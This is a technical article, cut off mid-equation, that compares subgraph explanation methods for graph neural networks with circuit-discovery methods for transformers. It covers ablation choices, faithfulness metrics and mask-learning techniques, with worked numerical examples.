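# Lessons for transformer circuit analysis from subgraph explanation methods in graph neural networks

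## Input graphs, computation graphs and the search for a subgraph

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from a graph, which is a set of nodes and the edges between them. For example, a GNN might take a molecule, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges, and predict whether it is mutagenic (liable to cause genetic mutations). The prediction doesn't come with an explanation, so researchers have built methods called explainers. An explainer picks out a small part of the input graph, called the explanation subgraph, as what accounts for the prediction. For a mutagenic molecule, this might be a nitro group, which is one nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms attached.

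Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithms a trained network has learned, do a similar search inside language models. They draw the model itself as a graph of components and look for a circuit, a small subgraph that accounts for one behaviour. Both fields learn numerical masks over edges, penalise large subgraphs, and check results by removing edges and watching the output. GNN researchers have found many ways in which this procedure misleads. Whether circuit researchers should expect the same problems depends first on what nodes and edges represent in each field.

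### Message passing in a GNN

A GNN works in layers, and at each layer every node gets a new state, a vector of numbers that describes it. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, divide the update into three steps. The network computes a message for each edge from the states of the two nodes at its ends. It then aggregates the messages that arrive at a node, usually as a sum, mean or maximum, and finally combines the aggregate with the node's previous state. For node $i$ at layer $l$, with $r_{ij}$ as the type of the edge:

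$$m_{ij}^{l} = \mathrm{MSG}(h_i^{l-1}, h_j^{l-1}, r_{ij}), \qquad M_i^{l} = \mathrm{AGG}(\{m_{ij}^{l}\}), \qquad h_i^{l} = \mathrm{UPDATE}(M_i^{l}, h_i^{l-1})$$

Suppose each state is a single number. Node $v$ has state 1, and its neighbours $a$, $b$ and $c$ have states 2, 4 and 6. Each message is half the sender's state, so $v$ receives 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. Let the update add the node's own state, subtract 4 and turn any negative result into 0. The new state of $v$ is then $1 + 6 - 4 = 3$. Removing the edge from $c$ reduces the sum of the messages to 3 and the new state to 0, while removing only the edge from $a$ reduces the new state to 2. On this evidence, the edge from $c$ matters more than the edge from $a$. Explainers rely on comparisons of this kind.

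Even here, "removing an edge" can mean more than one operation, as *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) points out. If $v$ averaged its messages, deleting the edge from $c$ would leave an average of 1.5, while setting $c$'s message to zero would leave 1.

After a second layer, the state of $v$ also depends on its neighbours' neighbours, and after $L$ layers it depends on everything within $L$ steps. Ying and colleagues call this region the node's computation graph, a term transformer researchers use for something else.

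### The transformer as a graph of components

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each contain several attention heads and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"). The heads move information from one token position to another; the MLP block processes each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote this architecture in an equivalent form that makes its connections easier to follow. Each token position carries a vector, the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream through a linear projection and writes by adding its own output back in. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer $i$ is

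$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the attention output, $m^{(i)}$ the MLP output, and $r^{(0)}$ the embedding, the vector that stands for the token at the start.

The edges come from this sum. Suppose that, along one direction of the stream, the embedding contributes 2, one head adds 3 and another adds −1. A later component reads the total, 4, but a researcher can separate the three contributions and change only one. Every component therefore has an edge to every later component, however many layers lie between them. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) stress in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that replacing a head's whole output changes the input of every later component, whereas replacing it on a single edge changes the input of only the component that edge leads to.

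An attention head has three inputs. Its queries and keys determine which earlier positions it draws on, and its values determine what it copies from them. An earlier component can affect a head through any of the three, so circuit researchers often give each input its own edges, which makes the graph grow quickly. GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Its graph has three inputs per head, one per MLP block and one for the final output. Drawing an edge to each input from the embedding and every earlier component gives 32,491 edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports about 32,000, which agrees with this count.

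Most transformers apply a nonlinear rescaling to the residual stream before each component reads from it. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that circuit methods count this step as part of the receiving component. The graph then remains an exact description of the model, but an edge is no longer a fixed linear map.

### Part of the input or part of the model

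A GNN explainer usually selects part of the input, whereas a transformer circuit is part of the model. The edges a GNN uses are part of its input data, and the same trained functions run on every edge of every graph. If a researcher removes a bond from a molecule's graph, those functions stay the same but process a different molecule. A transformer's architecture fixes the edges of its computation graph in advance, so removing one changes the model and leaves the prompt as it was.

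Explanation subgraphs and circuits also differ in how much they cover. An explanation subgraph typically accounts for one prediction, so two molecules get separate subgraphs. A circuit accounts for a task, which Conmy and colleagues define by a set of prompts on which the model's predictions show a pattern and a second set on which the pattern is absent. All the prompts in the first set share one circuit. An explanation subgraph can therefore score well because of a quirk of its one example. A circuit is less likely to, but a good average over many prompts can hide the ones on which it fails.

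Neither rule is strict. Ying and colleagues also describe a version of their method that merges the explanations of many instances into one prototype, and Arora and colleagues let a circuit's nodes and edges vary with the input.

Some GNN methods sit between the two. Unroll a two-layer GNN on one molecule and every bond appears twice, once per layer, and nothing forces an explainer to keep or drop both copies together. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, select a separate subgraph for each layer with a method they call GraphMask. Where GraphMask drops an edge, it replaces the message $m$ with a learned baseline $b$:

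$$\tilde{m} = z\,m + (1 - z)\,b, \qquad z \in \{0, 1\}$$

GraphMask substitutes a baseline for the messages it removes because a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours can become unstable when a node suddenly has few. In a question-answering GNN, 51.6% of the edges it kept were in the lowest layer, 28.8% in the next and 19.6% in the top one. Coreference edges, which link mentions of the same thing, were kept only in the lowest layer, a pattern that a single subgraph of the input could not have shown.

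*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020) scores sequences of edges through successive layers, which reveals whether two nodes exchanged a message early or late, and *FlowX* (2022) scores similar multi-step message flows. These methods come close to circuit analysis. A molecule cannot have a bond in layer one but not in layer two, so removing an edge at a single layer is an intervention on the computation. The methods still differ from circuit analysis because each subgraph they produce belongs to one input graph. But they are the best place to look for failures that carry over to transformer circuits, since they remove messages inside a running model.

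### The indirect object task

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), which Miller and colleagues call the most studied circuit in any language model. A clean prompt elicits the behaviour. A typical one is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which should be continued with "Mary". The matching corrupted prompt keeps the sentence frame but uses three unrelated names: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name occurs twice, so the rule "give the name that has not been repeated" no longer gives a single answer.

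The usual measure of success is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model gives to a possible next token, and the logit difference is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 Small, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also uses the task and reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. This figure is probably lower because the right name has to score higher than every other token, not just the other name. Wang and colleagues' data support this explanation, since the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%.

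The circuit Wang and colleagues found contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred before. Others use that information to shift the attention of a last group, the name mover heads, away from the repeated name, so that the name movers copy the other name to the output. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by removing only attention heads, leaving all the MLP blocks running. When they knocked out every MLP block after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The circuit therefore describes which heads matter when the rest of the network is intact.

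### Zero, mean and resample ablation

When a head is removed from a running transformer, later components still need an input, so ablation replaces the head's output with another value, chosen to delete the information that the head carried. Suppose that a head's output along some direction is 5 on the clean prompt, 2 on the corrupted one, and 3 on average over many corrupted prompts. Zero ablation replaces the 5 with 0, mean ablation replaces it with 3, and resample ablation, also known as activation patching or interchange intervention, replaces it with 2.

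Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation. They argued that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. Their results with zeros were also noisy. Mean ablation removes only the information that varies among the averaged prompts, so it can preserve the fact that a head is writing a name while removing which name it is. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so averaging over IOI prompts would preserve the signal that a name has been repeated, which the circuit should have to supply itself. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three different names.

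Conmy and colleagues prefer resample ablation. They cite an argument that replacing activations with zeros or means pushes the model too far from activations it could produce, whereas a resampled value comes from a real prompt. But the resampled value also carries that prompt's content, here the names Gary, Nora and Naomi. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to choices like this.

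The same decision arises in GNN explainers, though it is less obvious. In a GNN that sums its messages, deleting an edge is equivalent to zero-ablating its message. GraphMask replaces the message with a learned baseline, which is more like mean ablation.

### Scoring a subgraph

The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) sets out the two scores that GNN researchers use most. Let $f(G)$ be the probability that the GNN gives to its predicted class on the whole graph $G$, let $S$ be the explanation subgraph, and let $G \setminus S$ be its complement, everything outside it. For one graph,

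$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+} = f(G) - f(G \setminus S), \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^{-} = f(G) - f(S)$$

and researchers average both over a test set. Take a GNN that calls a molecule mutagenic with probability 0.90. Without the nitro group the probability falls to 0.25, so Fid+ is 0.65. With only the nitro group it is 0.84, so Fid− is 0.06. A high Fid+ suggests that the subgraph is necessary for the prediction, and a low Fid− that it is sufficient. Fid− can even be negative, when the discarded parts had been lowering the probability. For one explainer on a set of sentiment graphs, the survey reports an average of about −0.11.

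A second version of each score records only whether the predicted class changes. In the example, a fall to 0.25 would score 1 and a fall to 0.84 would score 0.

Neither score measures the size of the explanation. As *Zorro* (2021) points out, a trivial explanation consisting of the complete input achieves the maximum Fid+, and its Fid− is zero. The survey therefore pairs the scores with sparsity, the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out, and recommends comparing explainers at equal sparsity. An explanation that keeps 6 of 20 bonds has a sparsity of 0.7.

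For circuits, Arora and colleagues use a normalised score. Let $m(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model, $m(C)$ that of the circuit with its complement ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ that of the model with every node ablated. Then

$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If the full model scores 3.5, the circuit 2.9 and the fully ablated model 0.5, faithfulness is $2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8$. If the fully ablated model scored 2.0 instead, the same circuit's faithfulness would be $0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6$, because much of its score could be reached without any circuit. Wang and colleagues did not subtract a baseline score. Their circuit scored 0.46 below the model's 3.56, and they reported that it achieved 87% of the model's performance. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the ablated part contained heads that worked against the right answer, as some heads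 in GPT-2 Small do.

Faithfulness in this sense measures sufficiency, as Fid− does, but a high value is good. To get the counterpart of Fid+, we ablate the circuit and keep the complement. Arora and colleagues put the complement's score into the same fraction and call the result completeness, which is ideally 0. If the complement alone scores 0.8 in the first example, completeness is $0.3 / 3.0 = 0.1$. Wang and colleagues use "completeness" for a different, more demanding test.

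### The steps both fields share

For all these differences, a GNN explainer and a circuit researcher go through the same four steps.

1. They choose a graph. For a GNN the data supply most of it, though someone still has to decide whether an edge counts once or once per layer. For a transformer the options run from whole heads and MLP blocks down to single neurons, with or without a separate node for each token position. Anything outside the chosen graph keeps running in every test, as the MLP blocks did in the IOI work.

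2. They score the edges or learn a mask over them. GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, fits a number between 0 and 1 for each edge. The algorithm of Conmy and colleagues works backwards from the output and tries deleting one edge at a time. Both consult the model's output while they choose.

3. They cut the result to a size. Ying and colleagues drop edges with low mask values, and Conmy and colleagues drop an edge if its removal shifts the output by less than a set threshold. On a task about comparing years, this left 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. The model does not dictate the threshold, and a different one would have given a different subgraph.

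4. They test the subgraph by removal, with Fid+ and Fid− or with normalised faithfulness. Often the test removes edges in the same way as the search did. A subgraph that owes its selection to some quirk of the removal will then pass the test because of that same quirk.

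## Learning which edges to keep

A molecule with 20 bonds has about a million possible subgraphs, and every further bond doubles the number. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges. Nobody can test every subgraph, so explainers and circuit methods take shortcuts. Some replace the yes-or-no choice about each edge with a number that gradient descent can adjust. Others remove edges one at a time without restoring any, or use gradients to estimate the effect of removing an edge. The shortcut used can change which edges are kept.

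### GNNExplainer

Ying and colleagues define the best explanation by mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Leaving node features aside, they look for

$$\max_{G_S} \; \mathrm{MI}(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S), \qquad |G_S| \le K$$

where $Y$ is the predicted label, $G_S$ a subgraph, $K$ a limit on its size, and $H$ the entropy, or uncertainty, of the GNN's predicted probabilities. The trained GNN stays fixed, so $H(Y)$ is a constant. Maximising the mutual information therefore means minimising the second term, that is, finding a small subgraph on which the GNN is as certain as possible.

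Minimising entropy can favour a subgraph that reverses the original prediction. Suppose a GNN gives a molecule a 0.90 probability of being mutagenic. A subgraph that keeps this probability at 0.90 has an entropy of 0.33, while one that lowers it to 0.01 has an entropy of 0.06 and would be preferred, even though the GNN now predicts that the molecule is not mutagenic. The objective that Ying and colleagues optimise in practice avoids this by fixing the class $\hat{y}$ to be explained and minimising $-\log P(\hat{y} \mid G_S)$, which is small only if the GNN still gives that class a high probability.

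To search by gradient descent, Ying and colleagues treat the subgraph as random, with each edge present independently with its own probability. They want to minimize the expected loss over these random subgraphs. Estimating this loss would take many runs of the GNN, so they instead run it once on the average graph, in which each edge's weight equals its probability. They justify this substitution by Jensen's inequality, which requires convexity, though they admit that neural networks are not convex. They also call the loss on the average graph an upper bound on the expected loss, but for a convex loss Jensen's inequality makes it a lower bound. A low loss on the average graph therefore does not guarantee a low loss on the random subgraphs. Ying and colleagues defend the procedure empirically, reporting that it often led to good explanations.

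He and Mishne (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, write out the objective that most implementations use, including two penalties. With $\omega_e$ as the mask value of edge $e$ and $|E|$ as the number of edges, it is

$$\min_{\omega} \; -\log P(\hat{y} \mid G_\omega) \;+\; \alpha \sum_e \omega_e \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|E|} \sum_e \big[\omega_e \log \omega_e + (1-\omega_e)\log(1-\omega_e)\big]$$

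Here $G_\omega$ is the input graph with its edges weighted by the mask. Each $\omega_e$ is the sigmoid of an unrestricted number, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The $\alpha$ term penalises the mask's size and pushes every mask value towards 0 equally strongly. The $\beta$ term penalises values between 0 and 1. The quantity it averages over the edges is 0 for a mask value of 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.69 for a value of 0.5.

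Mask values start at about 0.5 on average, where the indecision penalty has no slope. As He and Mishne point out, the other two loss terms therefore decide the first step, and the indecision penalty then pushes each value further in the same direction. If the other terms always favour that direction, this only saves time. If they would have changed direction later, the early push could leave the value on the wrong side of 0.5.

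Ying and colleagues ran 100 to 300 steps for each prediction. They chose the highest threshold that still left an explanation of the required size, and kept the connected piece containing the node to be explained. They set the size to 10 on real data and to the size of the planted pattern on synthetic graphs, but a user with a new model would not know the pattern's size. On the synthetic graphs, GNNExplainer's edge scores were on average 17.1% more accurate than those of the alternatives, which used gradients or attention weights.

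In a GNN that sums its messages, an edge mask value of 0.6 multiplies the message by 0.6, and a value of 0 deletes it. For node features, Ying and colleagues instead replaced masked values with values drawn from the data, much as resample ablation does in a transformer. They did this because a feature can matter even when its value is close to zero, and multiplying that value by a small number changes almost nothing. The same argument applies to messages, but the edge mask doesn't replace them with sampled values.

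### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer starts from scratch for every prediction. PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, trains one small neural network to produce the masks for many graphs. For each edge, this network takes the states that the GNN has computed for the two endpoints, joined into one vector, and returns a score $\omega_{ij}$. Unlike the mask value in GNNExplainer, the score can be any number. A random draw then turns it into a mask value, by a formula that *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives as

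$$e_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\omega_{ij} + \log u - \log(1-u)}{\tau}\right), \qquad u \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,1)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $\tau$ a temperature. Take an edge with a score of 1. If the draw is $u = 0.5$, the mask value is 0.73 at temperature 1 and 0.99 at temperature 0.2. If the draw is $u = 0.2$, the values are 0.41 and 0.13. A low temperature thus moves the samples towards 0 and 1. At any temperature, 73% of the draws for this edge give a value above one half.

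The randomness enters through $u$, which does not depend on the score, so gradients can pass through the formula to train the small network. A plain coin toss would have no useful derivative with respect to the score. The training loss compares the GNN's prediction on the masked graph with its original prediction and adds a penalty on mask size. As in GNNExplainer, the mask values weight the edges of the input graph.

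Once trained, the network can score the edges of a new graph without further optimisation, so PGExplainer is an amortised explainer, as is GraphMask. Luo and colleagues assume that edges are selected independently given the input graph, which limits the explanations PGExplainer can represent. Suppose a prediction needs either of two edges but not both. If each has a probability of 0.5, the sampler will keep both a quarter of the time and neither another quarter. Two independent probabilities can guarantee exactly one edge only by fixing in advance which one it is.

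### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues call their algorithm ACDC, for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It uses no mask values between 0 and 1. The current subgraph $H$ begins as the full computation graph $G$, and the algorithm visits components from the output back to the input. At each component, it tries replacing the message on one incoming edge with the message from the corrupted prompt. It removes the edge for good if

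$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $\tau$ is now a threshold. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here the subgraph's next-token predictions from the full model's. It is 0 when the two agree exactly.

The test compares each removal with the current subgraph, not with the full model, so small losses can add up. With a threshold of 0.01, a hundred removals that each add a loss of 0.009 would all pass, and the subgraph would end up 0.9 away from the full model. The order of removal can also matter. Conmy and colleagues visit later layers first, and in one of their experiments the order in which they tried a component's incoming edges changed the result.

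ACDC tends to miss components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name mover heads in the IOI circuit. It recovered none of these heads when it scored edges by logit difference, because removing them improves that score. With KL divergence, which penalises any departure from the model's output, it found them only at very small thresholds.

### Subnetwork Probing and Edge Pruning

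Subnetwork Probing began as a way to test what a pretrained language model encodes about grammar. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) learns a mask over the model's weights that leaves a subnetwork that can do a task such as labelling parts of speech. Conmy and colleagues turned it into a circuit method by masking components such as heads and MLP blocks. They dropped the linear classifier that read out the grammatical labels, trained the mask to match the model's own output by KL divergence, and used each mask value to mix the clean activation with the corrupted one instead of with zero.

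Its loss, given in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), is the average prediction loss over random masks plus $\lambda$ times a penalty on non-zero mask values, known as an L0 penalty. This penalty is the same for a mask value of 0.1 as for a value of 1, whereas GNNExplainer's size penalty is a tenth as large for 0.1.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the masks on edges. If $y_j$ is component $j$'s output on the clean prompt and $\tilde{y}_j$ its output on the corrupted one, component $i$ computes

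$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j<i} \big[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\big]\Big)$$

Bhaskar and colleagues give each component its own mixture of earlier outputs instead of one shared residual stream, so they have to store all of those outputs separately, which takes more memory.

Each $z$ comes from a hard-concrete distribution, which stretches a sample like PGExplainer's beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then clips it:

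$$s = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{u}{1-u} + \log\alpha\right), \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,s - 0.1))$$

The clipping lets a gate be exactly 0 or 1. A gate is exactly 0 in about 3% of draws when the learned parameter $\log\alpha$ is 0, and in about 71% when it is −3. The number of non-zero gates provides no gradient, but the probability that a gate is non-zero changes smoothly with $\log\alpha$, so training can reduce the expected number.

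Edge Pruning trains its masks toward a target sparsity instead of using a fixed penalty per edge. Bhaskar and colleagues add the term $\lambda_1(t - s) + \lambda_2(t - s)^2$ to the KL loss, where $s$ is now the current share of removed edges and $t$ is a target that rises during training. They update both $\lambda$ values by gradient ascent while training the masks to minimize the same loss, so the penalty grows while sparsity is below the target. High sparsity was hard to reach with edge masks alone. Adding masks on whole components solved this, because closing one removes all of that component's outgoing edges at once.

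Edge Pruning's advantage over ACDC on GPT-2 Small depended on the task. The two methods were about equally faithful at low sparsity on a gendered-pronoun task and on IOI with a single sentence template. With 30 IOI templates, Edge Pruning's circuit was as faithful at 98.8% sparsity as ACDC's was at 96.8%, where it had about 2.65 times as many edges. At 96.6% sparsity and with 200 prompts for the search, Edge Pruning's circuit had a KL divergence of 0.25 from the model, compared with 0.92 for ACDC's. Choosing at random between the two names would give a KL divergence of 0.69. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes and ACDC took more than five hours. Bhaskar and colleagues measured faithfulness on prompts not used in the search, which earlier work had not done.

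They then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges, on true-or-false expressions such as "(True and False) or True". They searched for one circuit using prompts that contained an instruction and another using prompts that contained three worked examples.

| Part of CodeLlama-13B | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
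| Circuit found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Circuit found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit keeps less than 0.04% of the edges and stays within three points of the full model's accuracy on its own type of prompt. The match is less close than those accuracies suggest, since the instruction circuit gave the same answer as the full model on only 90% of prompts, and the circuit for worked examples on 91.25%. The shared edges suggest that the model uses much, but not all, of the same machinery for both types of prompt. When tested on the other circuit's type of prompt, the instruction circuit scores 14.75 points below the full model, and the circuit for worked examples 6.25 points below. Each search needed 32 H100 processors for about 35 hours, and Bhaskar and colleagues could interpret only a small region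 of the result.

### What replaces a masked edge

| Method | How it selects | What a removed edge or component supplies |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Fits a mask value for each edge, for one prediction | Nothing |
| PGExplainer | Trains a network that scores edges from their endpoints | Nothing |
| ACDC | Tries removing one edge at a time | Its value on the corrupted prompt, or zero |
| Subnetwork Probing, circuit version | Fits hard-concrete gates on components | Its value on the corrupted prompt |
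| Edge Pruning | Fits hard-concrete gates on edges | Its value on the corrupted prompt, or zero |

The differences in the last column affect what the methods can find. Suppose an edge carries the value 5 on both the clean and the corrupted prompt, and the model needs that value. Substituting the corrupted value changes nothing, so a circuit method can drop the edge. With a GNN explainer that sets the message to 0, the output would change. A circuit found with corrupted activations contains the edges that carry the difference between the two prompts, which may be fewer than the edges the model needs to do the task.

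The choice of replacement activations mattered a lot when Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two small transformers compiled from known programs. ACDC recovered the known circuits poorly with corrupted activations, but with zeros it recovered them perfectly at any threshold above 0. Bhaskar and colleagues also used zeros for these two programs, and Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly. Zeros are still risky in ordinary language models, though.

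### From soft masks to hard ones

A learned mask gives each edge a number, but an explanation has to either include the edge or leave it out. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) describes the usual last step for GNN explainers as keeping the $k$ edges with the highest values. The resulting subgraph may behave quite differently from the masked graph that training optimised.

Suppose two edges each contribute 4 to a prediction that needs a total of at least 4.5. With both mask values at 0.6, each edge contributes 2.4, and the total of 4.8 is enough. If a researcher then keeps only one edge at full strength, the total is 4 and the prediction fails. The size penalty encourages these intermediate mask values, because two edges at 0.6 add 1.2 to the penalty, while two whole edges add 2. The indecision penalty discourages them, but only if its weight is high enough.

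The example also shows how GNNExplainer can go wrong by replacing many random subgraphs with their average. If each edge is present with probability 0.6, both are present only 36% of the time, so the prediction fails in 64% of the subgraphs even though it holds in the average graph. Hard-concrete gates reduce this problem because many training samples contain exact zeros, so these failures enter the loss and push both probabilities up. PGExplainer's samples have much the same effect at low temperature. ACDC avoids the problem because it tests only whole edges. Here it keeps both edges, since removing either one breaks the prediction.

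Learned masks cause the same problem in transformers. If a head's output is 5 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one, a gate of 0.6 gives later components 3.8, a value that neither prompt produces. Edge Pruning still has to round such gates at the end. Bhaskar and colleagues choose the cutoff so that the share of edges kept equals the average mask value, and this cutoff usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. They report the faithfulness of the rounded circuit, so their figures include any damage from rounding, which a score for the soft mask alone would leave out.

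### Gradients as a cheap substitute

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of replacing every edge without replacing any of them. It runs the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt to get the change in each edge's message, and uses a backward pass to get the gradient of a metric $L$, such as the logit difference. For an edge $e$ into a component whose clean input is $u$,

$$\mathrm{score}(e) = (\tilde{m}_e - m_e)^{\top}\, \nabla_u L(u)$$

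where $m_e$ and $\tilde{m}_e$ are the clean and corrupted messages. The score is exact if the metric depends linearly on the component's input. In Bhaskar and colleagues' IOI test with 200 prompts, EAP took 21 seconds, but its circuit had a KL divergence of 3.47, against 0.92 for ACDC.

Saturation is one cause of error. Suppose the metric rises one-for-one with $u$ up to 3 and then stays flat, and an edge moves $u$ from 5 on the clean prompt to 0 on the corrupted one. The metric falls by 3, but EAP scores the edge as zero because the slope at 5 is zero. EAP-IG, the integrated-gradients form, averages the slope at several points between the clean and corrupted states. The slope is 0 for the first two fifths of the way and 1 for the rest, so the average is 0.6. Multiplying this by the change of −5 gives the correct effect, −3.

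GNN researchers have also found that gradients can sometimes replace a learned mask. He and Mishne prove that for a GNN with a single linear layer, GNNExplainer's mutual information is highest when the subgraph contains exactly the edges that contribute positively to the predicted class. For deeper networks on two-class tasks, they prove a result about one edge at a time. If raising an edge's mask value always raises the predicted class's score across the range from 0 to 1, the best value is 1, and if it always lowers the score, the best value is 0. The sign of the gradient at any mask value is then enough to determine whether to keep the edge.

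They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two masks are proportional, to compare GNNExplainer's masks with a simple rule that keeps every edge with a positive gradient. The similarity was 0.998 for a one-layer GNN that decided whether a node had more red or blue neighbours, and 0.847 for a four-layer GNN that predicted a node's distance from an infected node. They also checked how often the theorem's condition holds on real data. As the mask value moved from 1 to 0, only a small percentage of gradients changed sign in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification, which includes tasks such as predicting mutagenicity. So the theorem does not cover most edges in graph classification, even where the two masks look alike.

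When the approximation holds, a high mask value means only that an edge helps. An edge that adds 0.01 to the score and one that adds 10 can both end up near 1. Edges that count against the prediction end up near 0, like edges that have no effect. He and Mishne could recover the opposing edges in the red-and-blue task by running GNNExplainer again with the other class as its target. ACDC has trouble with negative name movers for the same reason when its metric is the logit difference.

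The shortcut does not work for Edge Pruning without changes. When all gates are open, the derivative of a metric such as the logit difference with respect to an edge's gate is the edge's EAP score with the sign reversed. But Edge Pruning minimises the KL divergence from the full model. With all gates open, this divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero for every edge and has no sign to use.

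### A GNN explainer applied to transformers

Tan and colleagues tested whether graph-learning methods can find transformer circuits. They adapted PGExplainer so that a small network scores each edge of a transformer's computation graph from the linear map between the components it connects, which depends only on the model's weights. They then sampled a mask from these scores and, as the transformer ran, replaced the messages on dropped edges with corrupted ones. Training rewarded masks that preserved the clean output. They trained a new scoring network for each model-task pair, so their version, unlike PGExplainer, is not amortised.

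They also built an amortised method, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), which trains a GNN on transformers whose circuits are already known and then applies it to new ones. The GNN receives each edge's gradients and its clean and corrupted messages. In the version they selected, every edge of the transformer becomes a node, and two nodes are connected if one edge leads into the other. Message passing can therefore adjust an edge's score based on the edges around it.

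The known circuits came from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to follow given programs, and from eight more models that Tan and colleagues made in the same way. They used 25 model–task pairs for training and selection and 16 for the final test, keeping pairs with matching programs or circuits on the same side of the split. Their main measure was edge AUROC, the chance that a random circuit edge scores higher than a random edge outside the circuit. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

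The adapted PGExplainer reached a median AUROC of 0.950, and GCL reached 0.946. Only EAP-IG had a higher median. Without message passing, GCL's median fell to 0.926. Retraining with different random seeds moved each GCL median by about 0.014, so the 0.020 gap between them is weak evidence that message passing helps.

These figures come from circuits at ten fixed sizes. The ranking changed when Tan and colleagues used every possible cutoff instead, and the first column of the table below gives those results. The next two columns give precision (the share of selected edges that belong to the known circuit) and recall (the share of the known circuit that the method found) for circuits with no more edges than the known one. The last column averages faithfulness over circuits of increasing size.

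| Method | Median AUROC, all cutoffs | Median precision | Median recall | Mean faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.956 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.945 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.831 |
| GCL | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 | 0.820 |
| PGExplainer, adapted | 0.887 | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.894 |
| GCL without message passing | 0.858 | 0.381 | 0.300 | 0.809 |
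| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.952 |
| Subnetwork Probing, components | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.861 |

The comparison in the first column is not perfectly even, because ACDC and Subnetwork Probing contribute at most 16 points to their curves and selection under this scoring picked a different version of GCL. But precision and recall also favour ACDC and the two gradient methods over both new methods. A method can have a high AUROC despite poor precision because the known circuits are small, with a median of 5.7% of the edges, so it can rank most edges correctly even when half the edges in the circuit it selects are wrong.

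Subnetwork Probing on edges found circuits that preserved the models' behaviour almost as well as ACDC's but included fewer than half of the known edges, so high faithfulness does not guarantee correctness. EAP did better on Tan and colleagues' small models than in Bhaskar and colleagues' IOI test. This fits Bhaskar and colleagues' suggestion that approximations like EAP work well on simple tasks.

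Tan and colleagues' case for using a GNN rests on interactions between edges. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the changes in the metric when a researcher replaces edge 1 or edge 2 alone, and $\delta_{12}$ the change when both go together. The interaction is $I = \delta_{12} - \delta_1 - \delta_2$. For two edges into the same input $u$ of a component, and for small changes $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$ in their messages, they prove that

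$$I \approx \Delta m_1^{\top}\, Q\, \Delta m_2$$

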